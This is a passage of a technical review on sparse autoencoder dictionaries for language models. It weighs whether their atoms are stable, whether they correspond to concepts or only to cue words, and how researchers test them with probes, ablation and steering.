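Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on document vectors from two large embedding models, using 90 million texts. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Matching atoms by when they fired instead of by direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

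Directions also matched between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. The share that matched ranged from 26% to 59%, depending on the pair of collections. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, gave matches of at most 15% and usually far less. Similar text therefore doesn't fully explain the match between dictionaries.

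The clearest test of absorption used prefixes. The table shows how often the best atom for texts starting with "a" fired on four groups of them:

| Number of atoms | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired in place of the general "a" atom in most of their cases, and their directions included part of the general "a" direction. In the largest, the general atom fired on nearly all of these cases again. The largest dictionaries also had more active atoms per text, and when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones the same number, the dip disappeared. That fits the sermon calculation, in which using one atom instead of two is better only if activity is penalized.

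The 70% and 30% figures are compatible. Peng and colleagues asked whether the atoms of a small dictionary appear in larger ones, and a small dictionary contains mostly common features. About 2,900 persistent atoms would make up only 2% of a 131,072-atom dictionary. Paulo and Belrose compared equally large dictionaries, including all their rare atoms, and required the encoder weights to match as well. They too found that the atoms that fired most often tended to appear in every run, while the rarest did not. They also used activations from inside language models, whereas Peng and colleagues used whole-document embeddings.

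### What persistence says about concepts

An atom can be stable without being a concept. The prefix atoms in Peng and colleagues' own test are stable, but they track spelling. Paulo and Belrose found an atom for percent signs in two separate runs. In much earlier work by Arora and colleagues, most atoms of discourse reappeared with different random starts, and those atoms were groups of words that occur together. "Church" and "prayer" occur together in nearly every large collection of English text, so an atom for church vocabulary should be as stable as an atom for religion.

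Comparing dictionaries trained on different collections is more informative than comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because properties that happened to occur together in one collection may occur separately in another. An atom that mixed religion with sermon style in a dictionary trained on church websites would probably have no close match in one trained on an encyclopedia. A match would be some evidence that the atom does not depend on sermon style, but little evidence about whether it depends on cue words, which appear in both collections.

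Larger dictionaries can also separate meanings that a small one combines because they share a word. One atom in a 4,096-atom dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate atoms for these. Its atom for the films fired on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, even though the question didn't contain the word "transformers". But a large dictionary can still have atoms for words, and the largest one had an atom for the word "transform" itself.

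An unstable atom may still be meaningful. Two dictionaries could divide religious texts differently, one by tradition and the other by whether the text concerns worship, doctrine or history. Few of their atoms would match, but each set as a whole could cover the subject well.

### Concept hierarchies

If a dictionary contained religion and its various forms as concepts, its atoms should fire in a way that reflects that hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues turn this into measurable requirements. When a specific atom fires, the general one should fire too, and usually at least as strongly. When the general atom fires, at least one of its specific atoms should often fire too. Across the cases where a specific atom fires, the general atom should fire more strongly when the specific one does.

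The two sermon dictionaries differ on the first requirement. In the dictionary with atoms along v₁ and v₂, the "religion" atom fires on 100% of the texts that activate the style atom. In the dictionary with the "sermon" atom, the figure is 0%. The requirement is therefore a useful check for absorption, and it needs no human labels once someone has chosen which atoms to compare. The last requirement can reveal the milder absorption that Grandien and colleagues found in their image dictionaries, where the general atom still fires, but more weakly.

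Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They looked for atoms that fire mostly where another atom also fires, and found 114,762 pairs of general and specific atoms in one of their largest dictionaries. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. These chains look like conceptual hierarchies, but the method would also link an atom for "prayer" to one for church vocabulary.

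### Concepts on curved surfaces

Both sides of the dispute over fixed units mostly discuss single directions, but some concepts may not have one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for these concepts lay along curved surfaces, or manifolds, with similar values close together. Moving an activation from Wednesday's typical position to Thursday's gradually changed the model's predictions, so the arrangement affected its output.

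A dictionary can capture a curved surface with a small group of atoms that fire at different strengths for every value, or tile it with many atoms that each cover a limited range. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found an untidy mixture of the two, which they call dilution. One atom might then fire only for temperatures near freezing, and its top examples would suggest a label such as "winter weather", even though the atom is one part of the model's representation of temperature.

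Curved surfaces could also explain some of the differences between runs. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a circle. Three atoms pointing at midnight, 8 am and 4 pm can rebuild any point on it, using at most two at a time. So can three atoms pointing at 4 am, noon and 8 pm. The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of the atoms as shared, even though both dictionaries can rebuild the same circle.

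Peng and colleagues reply that curved surfaces do not rule out basic features. A few separate features that become active in overlapping ranges can add up to a curve, and small groups of atoms in their dictionaries did recover such shapes for dates and colours. On either account, someone looking for the concept of time has to examine the group of atoms. Bhalla and colleagues suggest finding such groups by checking which atoms tend to fire together and which tend not to, because comparing the atoms' directions may not be enough to reveal them. This method also relies on patterns of co-occurrence in a corpus.

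## What probes with human labels can show

The labels discussed so far come from somebody looking at what makes an atom fire and then naming it. A probe instead learns to predict a property that people have already marked in a set of texts. Because people decide which texts are about religion before anyone looks at an atom, we can score the atom against their decision.

Most probes use logistic regression. Given an activation vector x, the probe estimates how likely it is that the text has the property:

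probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and offset b until its estimates fit the human labels. The weights are a direction in activation space, much like an atom's encoder weights, but the atom's weights come from training the dictionary to rebuild activations.

A common score for both is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen religious text gets a higher value than a randomly chosen text about something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The invented "religion" atom from the worked example has an AUC of 0.86 for religion and 0.94 for the presence of cue words, if we count all its firings as equally strong. We can compare the two properties because we fixed them beforehand.

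### Control tasks

A powerful probe might score well because it has learned the task itself, using little information from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a fixed random tag, so "church" might always have tag 12. These tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

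Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large network predicts nonsense labels almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

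Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe used this as a shortcut. A probe for religion could use the same shortcut by identifying words such as "church" and "prayer".

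*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks do not isolate the probe's own contribution. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A control task's random tags depend only on which word is present, and activations contain that information. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is powerful or that the activations make words easy to identify.

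A classifier that uses one atom can memorise almost nothing, since it can only set a threshold. Searching through thousands of atoms can still lead to overfitting, because some will fit a small set of labels by luck. Testing the chosen atom on new texts would expose most of these chance fits, but it would not expose an atom that follows church vocabulary rather than the topic itself.

### Information that the task does not need

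Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

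Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy for the past-tense version fell to 63.1%, still above chance. In an artificial task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c", which had no bearing on the answer, at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

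These networks were small and had one narrow task. A language model predicts all kinds of text, and almost any property helps with some of it, so the model probably makes some use of a direction for religion. But it may not use that direction for the task a researcher cares about. Ravichander and colleagues also point out that a probe finds some property correlated with the target, without showing which one. They think a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If a good probe cannot find a subject in a layer, there is reason to doubt an atom from that layer labeled with that subject.

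### How few units are enough

A sparse probe is limited to a few units, which helps locate the information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues applied this method to individual neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), before dictionaries became the usual tool. They used probes limited to k neurons to test more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

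Choosing the best k units is difficult because even when k is 2, 16,384 units form about 134 million possible pairs. A common shortcut is to rank the units by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the property, keep the top k, and fit a logistic regression to their activations.

Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of neurons in early layers represented phrases such as "social security", while each neuron also responded to many other things. In middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. They warn that their methods cannot conclusively establish that a neuron has only one meaning.

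A unit with high recall but low precision may respond to something broader than the target, or to several unrelated things. If researchers average activations over whole texts, they can fail to notice that a unit is too narrow. For example, a unit for French nouns can look the same as a unit for French, because nearly every French text contains nouns.

When one atom does nearly as well as a full probe, it captures most of what separates the two sets of texts. This is a real but modest finding about the dictionary, since Korznikov and colleagues' atoms with frozen directions also did fairly well on such tests. When one atom does poorly but 16 together do well, the information is in the dictionary but spread over several atoms, possibly because of splitting or absorption. Neither result shows whether the two sets of texts differ only in their subject.

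### Atoms against plain probes

If atoms were the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should have an advantage when examples are scarce or unreliable. Training it would only require finding the right atoms, while training a plain probe requires estimating a direction from thousands of numbers. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks, including ones about the sport an athlete plays, the subject of a news story and the emotion in a tweet.

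Most experiments used the last token's activation in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 atoms whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations, including plain logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues picked whichever method did best on separate validation data, as a practitioner would have to do before seeing the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the test results. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would have favoured SAEs unfairly.

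With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and would have done slightly worse on average for having the option. The harder conditions were:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced data:** between 5% and 95% of examples with the property.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped. The validation labels were wrong too, so here the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.
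- **Shifted data:** eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language.

SAE probes brought no improvement on average when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar in these conditions. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on shifted data.

The results depended heavily on which methods the SAE probes were compared with. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes used each atom's highest strength anywhere in the text, they did better on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks. That figure fell to 8.7% when the plain probes also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens. Kantamneni and Engels had published a favourable early account of SAE probes online, and revised it after trying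 stronger baselines.

This is evidence against treating these dictionaries' atoms as the model's own concepts, but it isn't decisive. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. Performance on most tasks also improved steadily as they let the probe use more atoms, which suggests that a single atom rarely captures everything the model represents about a subject.

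### High scores for the wrong reason

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the single best atom in a dictionary of about 131,000 and had GPT-4o label it. Some of the results were:

| Task | AUC of the best atom | Automatic label, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
| Is the place in Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
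| Is the news story fake? | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations |
| Does the headline date from Obama's presidency? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| Is the story on a given news topic? (three tasks) | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |

Judging by the human labels, the automatic label for the Italy atom is probably wrong. The atom separates Italian places from others so well that it is unlikely to be about scientific authors. The labelling model may have been given a list of Italian surnames, which could explain the error.

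The fake-news atom is a topic detector for conspiracies. It predicts the fake-news label because false stories in this dataset are often about conspiracies. It would probably flag an accurate report about a conspiracy theory and miss a false report about a company's earnings.

The last row is the clearest warning, because the same atom separated each of three news topics from the rest almost perfectly and also scored 1.000 on a task about whether a text is short. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it was responding to length. Someone who had tested it on only one of those topics would have seen an AUC of 0.99 and had an apparently good reason to name the atom after that topic.

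Accidents like this are common because researchers often take positive and negative examples from different places. Another task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. An atom that fires mostly on punctuation reached 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The plain probe had also learned to respond to punctuation, so the fault is in the dataset and can affect either method.

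Better negative examples would expose many of these cases. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may learn to detect people. If the negatives are names of people who aren't politicians, it may learn to detect anything political, such as the name of a party. A good set needs both non-politicians and political texts that name no politician. For religion, the matched negatives would include church-hall notices from the same parish newsletters as the religious texts.

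The AUC of our invented "religion" atom depends heavily on which passages we compare. It was 0.86 when we compared religious passages with all the others, nearly all of which had no cue words. If we compare the same religious passages with only the 60 non-religious passages that contain cue words, it drops to 0.53. On the 180 passages where words and subject disagree, it is 0.21, far worse than guessing.

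A control task can also target a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between labels and position but removed any other link between labels and states. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

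The same method would work for sources. Suppose that 90 of 100 religious texts come from a church website and 10 from a newspaper, and that the proportions are reversed for 100 non-religious texts. A probe that detects only the website is right 90% of the time. If we shuffle the labels within each source and train a new probe, it can still get 90% by detecting the source. A probe with 98% accuracy on the real labels therefore has a selectivity of only 8 points. If all the religious texts came from the website and all the others from the newspaper, shuffling within sources would change nothing. Selectivity would then be zero however well the probe detected religion, and we would need new texts to tell whether it detected religion or the source.

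Changing the corpus is therefore a useful second check. The "living room" atom's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French. They also had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the atom responded most to the English version and not at all to the French, which rules out that it detects the broader concept of a living room. An atom labelled as responding to laboratory equipment did marginally better on the French texts (0.65), which suggests that something else about the test set also correlated with the labels.

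People's labels can also be wrong. One atom seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard collection of grammar judgements. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from the collection, their vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the atom matched the vote better than a plain probe did. Kantamneni and colleagues infer that much of the collection is mislabelled. Some of the disputed sentences are bad English, but another ends "and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but grammatical. The atom and the models may both misclassify unusual sentences as ungrammatical.

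### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, accept these negative results but argue that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong use. In a probing task, somebody already knows the concept and wants to detect it. With a name and some examples, they can do that well in many ways, including training a plain probe or asking a language model. An SAE starts at a disadvantage because its atoms are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain more information than the activations do.

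A dictionary is more useful than a plain probe when nobody knows which concepts to look for. A probe can predict which headlines readers will click on, but it returns a single direction that mixes all the relevant concepts together. A dictionary provides thousands of separate candidates, each with a label that a person can read and check.

A researcher can use a dictionary to find a concept, then collect examples and train a plain probe to detect it.

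### From an atom to a hypothesis

Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a method that Movva and colleagues built on this idea to generate hypotheses. They train an SAE on embeddings of texts that have a measured outcome, such as headlines with their reader engagement, and select the atoms that best predict the outcome. A language model then labels each selected atom, and the label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or direct prompting, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

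To test such a hypothesis, a researcher can have people or a language model mark which headlines in a held-out set are about protests, then compare the engagement those headlines received with that of the rest. This test doesn't use the atom, which could have missed half the protest headlines and still have suggested a true hypothesis. For this reason, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that unreliable atoms do less harm in discovery than in detection, where every miss is an error in the result.

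So a topic detector is often good enough to suggest an idea. Suppose that two parties discuss inheritance tax equally often in their speeches, but one calls it the "death tax". An atom for that phrase would predict the speaker's party very well, and someone might carelessly label it "inheritance tax". Annotators who marked new speeches by subject would find no difference between the parties and reject the hypothesis that one discusses the tax more. Sometimes the wording itself is the finding. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite a comparison of two language models in which an SAE-based method showed that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts.

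The held-out test is less protective when a subject and a particular word usually appear together. Suppose 3% of readers click on headlines containing the word "protest", and 2% click on any other headline, including those about protests that avoid the word. If 80% of headlines about protests contain the word, headlines about protests will have an average click rate of 2.8%, against 2% for the rest. With enough data, the hypothesis that readers like stories about protests will pass the test, even though only the word affects clicks. An editor who ordered more coverage of protests but wrote headlines about "marches" and "unrest" would not raise the click rate. To catch this error, the researcher would have to compare headlines about protests with and without the word.

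Held-out tests can reject false leads, but they cannot recover hypotheses that the dictionary never suggested. If separate atoms detect sermons, prayers and Ramadan in place of the "religion" atom, that atom may predict the outcome too weakly for anyone to select it. A researcher who finds no atom for religion among the best predictors therefore should not conclude that religion makes no difference.

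## Does the model use the atom?

An atom can fire on the right texts and match human labels without affecting anything the language model does. SAE training optimizes only for sparse reconstruction, so a dictionary can contain an atom for something that later layers don't use.

Researchers test whether a model uses an atom by changing the atom's strength while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. These experiments have shown that some topic detectors affect the output. But atoms for single words often do too, so a model can use a "religion" atom even if the atom only tracks church vocabulary.

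### Removing an atom and turning it up

Let h be the activation vector at one token, zⱼ the strength of atom j there, and dⱼ the atom's direction. Ablation subtracts the atom's contribution, and the rest of the model then runs on the changed vector:

h′ = h − zⱼdⱼ

Steering sets the atom to a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

Setting α to 0 ablates the atom. A high α adds the atom's direction even where the atom was inactive, and a negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction.

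Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any token whose logit stays the same by about 2.7. Suppose a "religion" atom adds 0.5 to the logit of "prayer" for each unit of strength, and it fires at strength 3. Removing it lowers the logit by 1.5 and divides the odds of "prayer" by about 4.5. Steering it from strength 3 to 10 raises the logit by 3.5 and multiplies the odds by about 33. In real models the effect is rarely this regular, because the change also alters what later layers compute.

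If removing the atom makes predictions worse in religious texts, and removing other atoms of similar strength does not, the model was relying on that atom. If nothing changes, the model may not use the atom, or other atoms may supply the same information. Steering is weaker evidence of use, because α is often far higher than any strength the atom reaches in ordinary text. Steering also doesn't require a well-learned direction, since Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen dictionaries edited facts about as well as fully trained ones.

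Steering also does little to show whether an atom represents a subject or only the words associated with it. A model steered with an atom for religion should write about churches and prayer. An atom for church vocabulary could produce similar text, because it would directly make "church" and "prayer" more likely, and once those words appear, the model will tend to continue writing about religion.

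*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. An atom with the automatic label "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with "coff". The researchers strongly suppressed the atom and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without the suppression, the model wrote about a coffin, but with it the model used related words such as "casket". If they had tested only sentences about drinks, they might have seen "coffee" disappear and considered the label confirmed.

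The model was still writing about the same object when it used "casket", so the atom controls the choice of word. A similar check could help with a religion atom. If suppressing it makes the model replace "church" with "place of worship", the atom affects a word, but if the story moves to a secular setting, the atom affects something broader.

### The Arabic-script atom

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic checked a few atoms in unusual detail, including one that seemed to respond to Arabic script. It came from a dictionary of 4,096 atoms trained on a one-layer language model. They chose atoms that were easy to check, such as this one, where a program can recognise the Arabic characters and nobody has to judge what a text is about.

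The first check was the atom's precision. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom fired. That share rose with the strength of the firing, from 25% for the weakest firings to 98% for those stronger than 5.

To check recall, "Towards Monosemanticity" compares the atom's strength with a computed score for Arabic script over 40 million tokens and reports a correlation of 0.74. The atom missed some Arabic tokens, including a prefix that means "the". In the examples examined, another atom for Arabic script fired exactly where this one did not.

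They then looked at the output in three ways. They calculated from the model's weights which tokens the atom makes more likely, and these were mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them. When they removed the atom while the model processed Arabic text, it predicted the Arabic tokens less well, though in one passage it predicted a full stop better. Finally, they held the atom at its highest observed strength while the model continued a list of numbers, and they report that the resulting text fitted the label.

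The dictionary's training never used the model's output, so nothing in it forced an atom that fires on Arabic script to help predict Arabic script. The effects are therefore good evidence that the model uses the atom. But this is an easy case. The model has only one layer, so there is little between the atom and the output, and the effect is close to the simple arithmetic for "prayer". The usual doubt about cue words also hardly arises, as with an atom for French. The atom fires on Farsi and Urdu too, so it detects a script rather than a language.

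### The German neuron

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) traces a language detector's effects through several layers. The detector is a single neuron in Pythia-70M rather than a dictionary atom, but the same kind of test applies to atoms. On European Parliament text, the neuron distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.97.

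Mean ablation removes the neuron's information by fixing its activation at an average value, in this case its average on English text. This avoids giving later layers a value they would never normally receive. The ablation raised the model's loss on German text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by more than 10%.

The neuron affects predictions in two ways. It directly raises the logits of common German tokens, with almost no effect on common English ones. It also affects later neurons that detect the start of a common German sequence and predict how it continues. These later neurons activate only if the German neuron is active.

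Quirke and colleagues separated the routes with two experiments:

- **Direct effect:** they removed the German neuron but gave all later layers the activations from a normal run.
- **Indirect effect:** they left the neuron in place but gave the later layers the activations from a run without it.

They then tested 189 three-token sequences on which the neuron had a large effect. Removing it more than doubled the loss on these sequences, and the increase came through the later neurons. They had also checked the sequences when placed after 20 common German tokens in random order. Those tokens have no topic, so the mechanism evidently depends on the language, not the topic. Because they selected sequences with large effects, the figures don't describe German sequences in general.

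The neuron's history during training shows that a model can contain a good detector that it hardly uses. By checkpoint 13, an early saved copy of the model, the neuron already detected German with an F1 score of 0.9. At checkpoint 20, removing it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100.

Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most had no noticeable effect on predictions when removed one at a time. Many of them detected German only briefly during training, and removing one neuron at a time can miss the effect of neurons that duplicate each other. Still, the result shows that a high detection score is weak evidence that the model uses a neuron.

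A topic detector for religion could have a similar effect. It might help later neurons make "was celebrated" a more likely continuation of "mass", whereas in a physics text the word is followed by "of the electron". To show that the detector responds to the subject, a researcher would have to find this effect in passages without the usual church words.

### Atoms that respond and atoms that write

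An atom's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, but steering depends on the atom's effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They first listed the 20 tokens that each atom's direction promotes, using the logit lens, a shortcut that applies the model's output weights straight to the direction.

An atom's input score is the share of the tokens it fires on most strongly that appear on this list. For the output score, they boosted the atom while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that ranked highest:

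P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the boost minus P without it.

One atom in an early layer fired on "primary" and promoted the same word, so its input score was 0.82. Its output score was nearly zero, and moderate steering had no clear effect. Stronger steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". An atom in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promoted "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model describe a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

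Arad and colleagues sampled 100 atoms from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Few atoms scored high on both.

An atom can respond to a subject and still have a low input score. An atom that fires on the word "the" throughout a sermon and promotes "Lord" would have an input score of 0, even if it detected religion perfectly. The measure of successful steering is also narrow. It counts how many of the atom's own 20 promoted tokens appear in the new text, so an atom for church vocabulary could do very well on it. Choosing atoms with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this count from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4 per text.

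### Steering against simple baselines

*AxBench* (2025) compares atoms with simpler ways of steering a model towards a named concept. A language model rates each resulting text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction, and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that leaves out the concept gets 0, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

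Arad and colleagues applied their output score to the benchmark. The table compares some of their results for Gemma 2 9B with the benchmark's own:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Atoms, in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Atoms, in Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
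| Atoms, in Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Difference in means, a very simple baseline, steered better than the atoms in the original benchmark. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers along the result. The results for detection are similar. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises *AxBench* and related studies as suggesting that atoms are generally worse than probes and difference-in-means directions when the concept is known in advance.

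Arad and colleagues describe their gain as two- to threefold, but much of it was there before they filtered out any atoms. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 without the filter and to 0.470 with it. The filter itself raised the score by about 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose atoms had low output scores, although the other methods were still tested on them.

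Wrong labels can also make an atom look ineffective for steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They matched an atom to a tag such as "baseball" if the share of a post's tokens on which the atom fired predicted well whether the post had the tag. They then kept atoms with reasonable output scores and tuned the steering strength for each one. The selected atoms came close to LoRA on the benchmark but scored below prompting.

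Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting may be an unfair comparison in a study of a model's internal workings, because the model was trained to follow instructions. The comparison is still reasonable for someone who only wants text about baseball. Human tags improve the labels, but they don't settle whether an atom responds to the subject or only to its vocabulary, since posts tagged "baseball" are also full of baseball words. As a small precaution, *AxBench* instructs the writer of texts that contain a concept to avoid words from the concept's definition where possible, but it still allows other cue words.

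Girrbach and Akata conclude from their topic-model derivation that atoms are themes rather than steerable directions. The benchmark's low scores are consistent with a typical atom being a poor tool for steering. But the selected atoms are exceptions, and an atom could both mark a theme and influence the next word.

Selecting single atoms may also be wrong when a concept is split among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the atoms with the highest statistical scores did not give the best possible steering. Atoms with directions similar to a trained probe's tended to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, so adding these neighbours could help.

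### Atoms for single words

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that models use word detectors as well as atoms for real subjects, so an ablation effect doesn't distinguish one from the other. Cho, Wu and colleagues studied atoms tied to one word and its variants, in six models. They removed each atom wherever it fired and measured the change in the logit of its word. For comparison, they removed other atoms of similar strength.

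In 178 of 208 layers, removing the single-word atoms lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the others did. Cho and colleagues had chosen atoms whose directions resembled the word's input vector, which could have produced some of the effect. But the difference was still significant in eight of nine cases when they compared these atoms with others that resembled the vector about as closely.

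Significant effects can be small. Removing an atom lowered the logit by an average of 0.063 for ordinary nouns, which multiplies the word's odds by about 0.94. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.52, which multiplies the odds by about 0.59. Removing atoms in late layers changed the output much more than removing them in early layers, but early removals caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

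The results also depended on the dictionary. In Gemma 3 1B, the drop was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family of dictionaries and in 18 of 25 with another. An atom may therefore seem unnecessary because its dictionary spreads the same information over more atoms.

An atom for the word "church" could easily pass this kind of test and be part of how the model works without being a concept of religion.

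### The shape of an atom's effects

Removing an atom can matter a great deal without having the same effect everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed atoms from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts each. In every context, they calculated

Δ = logits without the atom − logits with it

and compared the directions of these changes. They used the dictionary's reconstruction for both runs, so that its errors would not count as effects of the atom.

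They distinguished atoms tied to information, such as the country a city is in, from atoms tied to an operation, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. To find the operation atoms, they looked for atoms that fired on nearly all examples of four tasks, which involved copying, looking up labels, applying made-up rules and translating.

Some of these atoms were clearly necessary. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together from one dictionary, accuracy at looking up labels fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine other atoms that fired about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6%. But of the 239 atoms selected across all tasks and dictionaries, only three changed the logits in one consistent direction. An atom for copying can't have one fixed effect on the output, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require making different words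 more likely.

Atoms tied to countries were only slightly more orderly. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had one consistent direction. Depending on which of the three dictionaries they came from, 14% to 36% had effects that varied in just a few directions. However, the selection was loose. It included 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 atoms in one dictionary, and a fifth of a dictionary is unlikely to be about countries.

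These findings are evidence against the view that an atom always pushes the output the same way. They are weaker evidence against the view that atoms are concepts. If an atom represents religion, removing it should make "fast" less likely in a story about Ramadan and "vows" less likely in a story about a church wedding. An atom that always promoted "church" would be a worse candidate for the concept, even though its effects would be more consistent.

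### Side effects

A concept should also be something a researcher can change without changing everything else. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 382,884 artificial sentences in which they controlled voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment, and domain (news, science, fantasy, or other). They trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B on these sentences.

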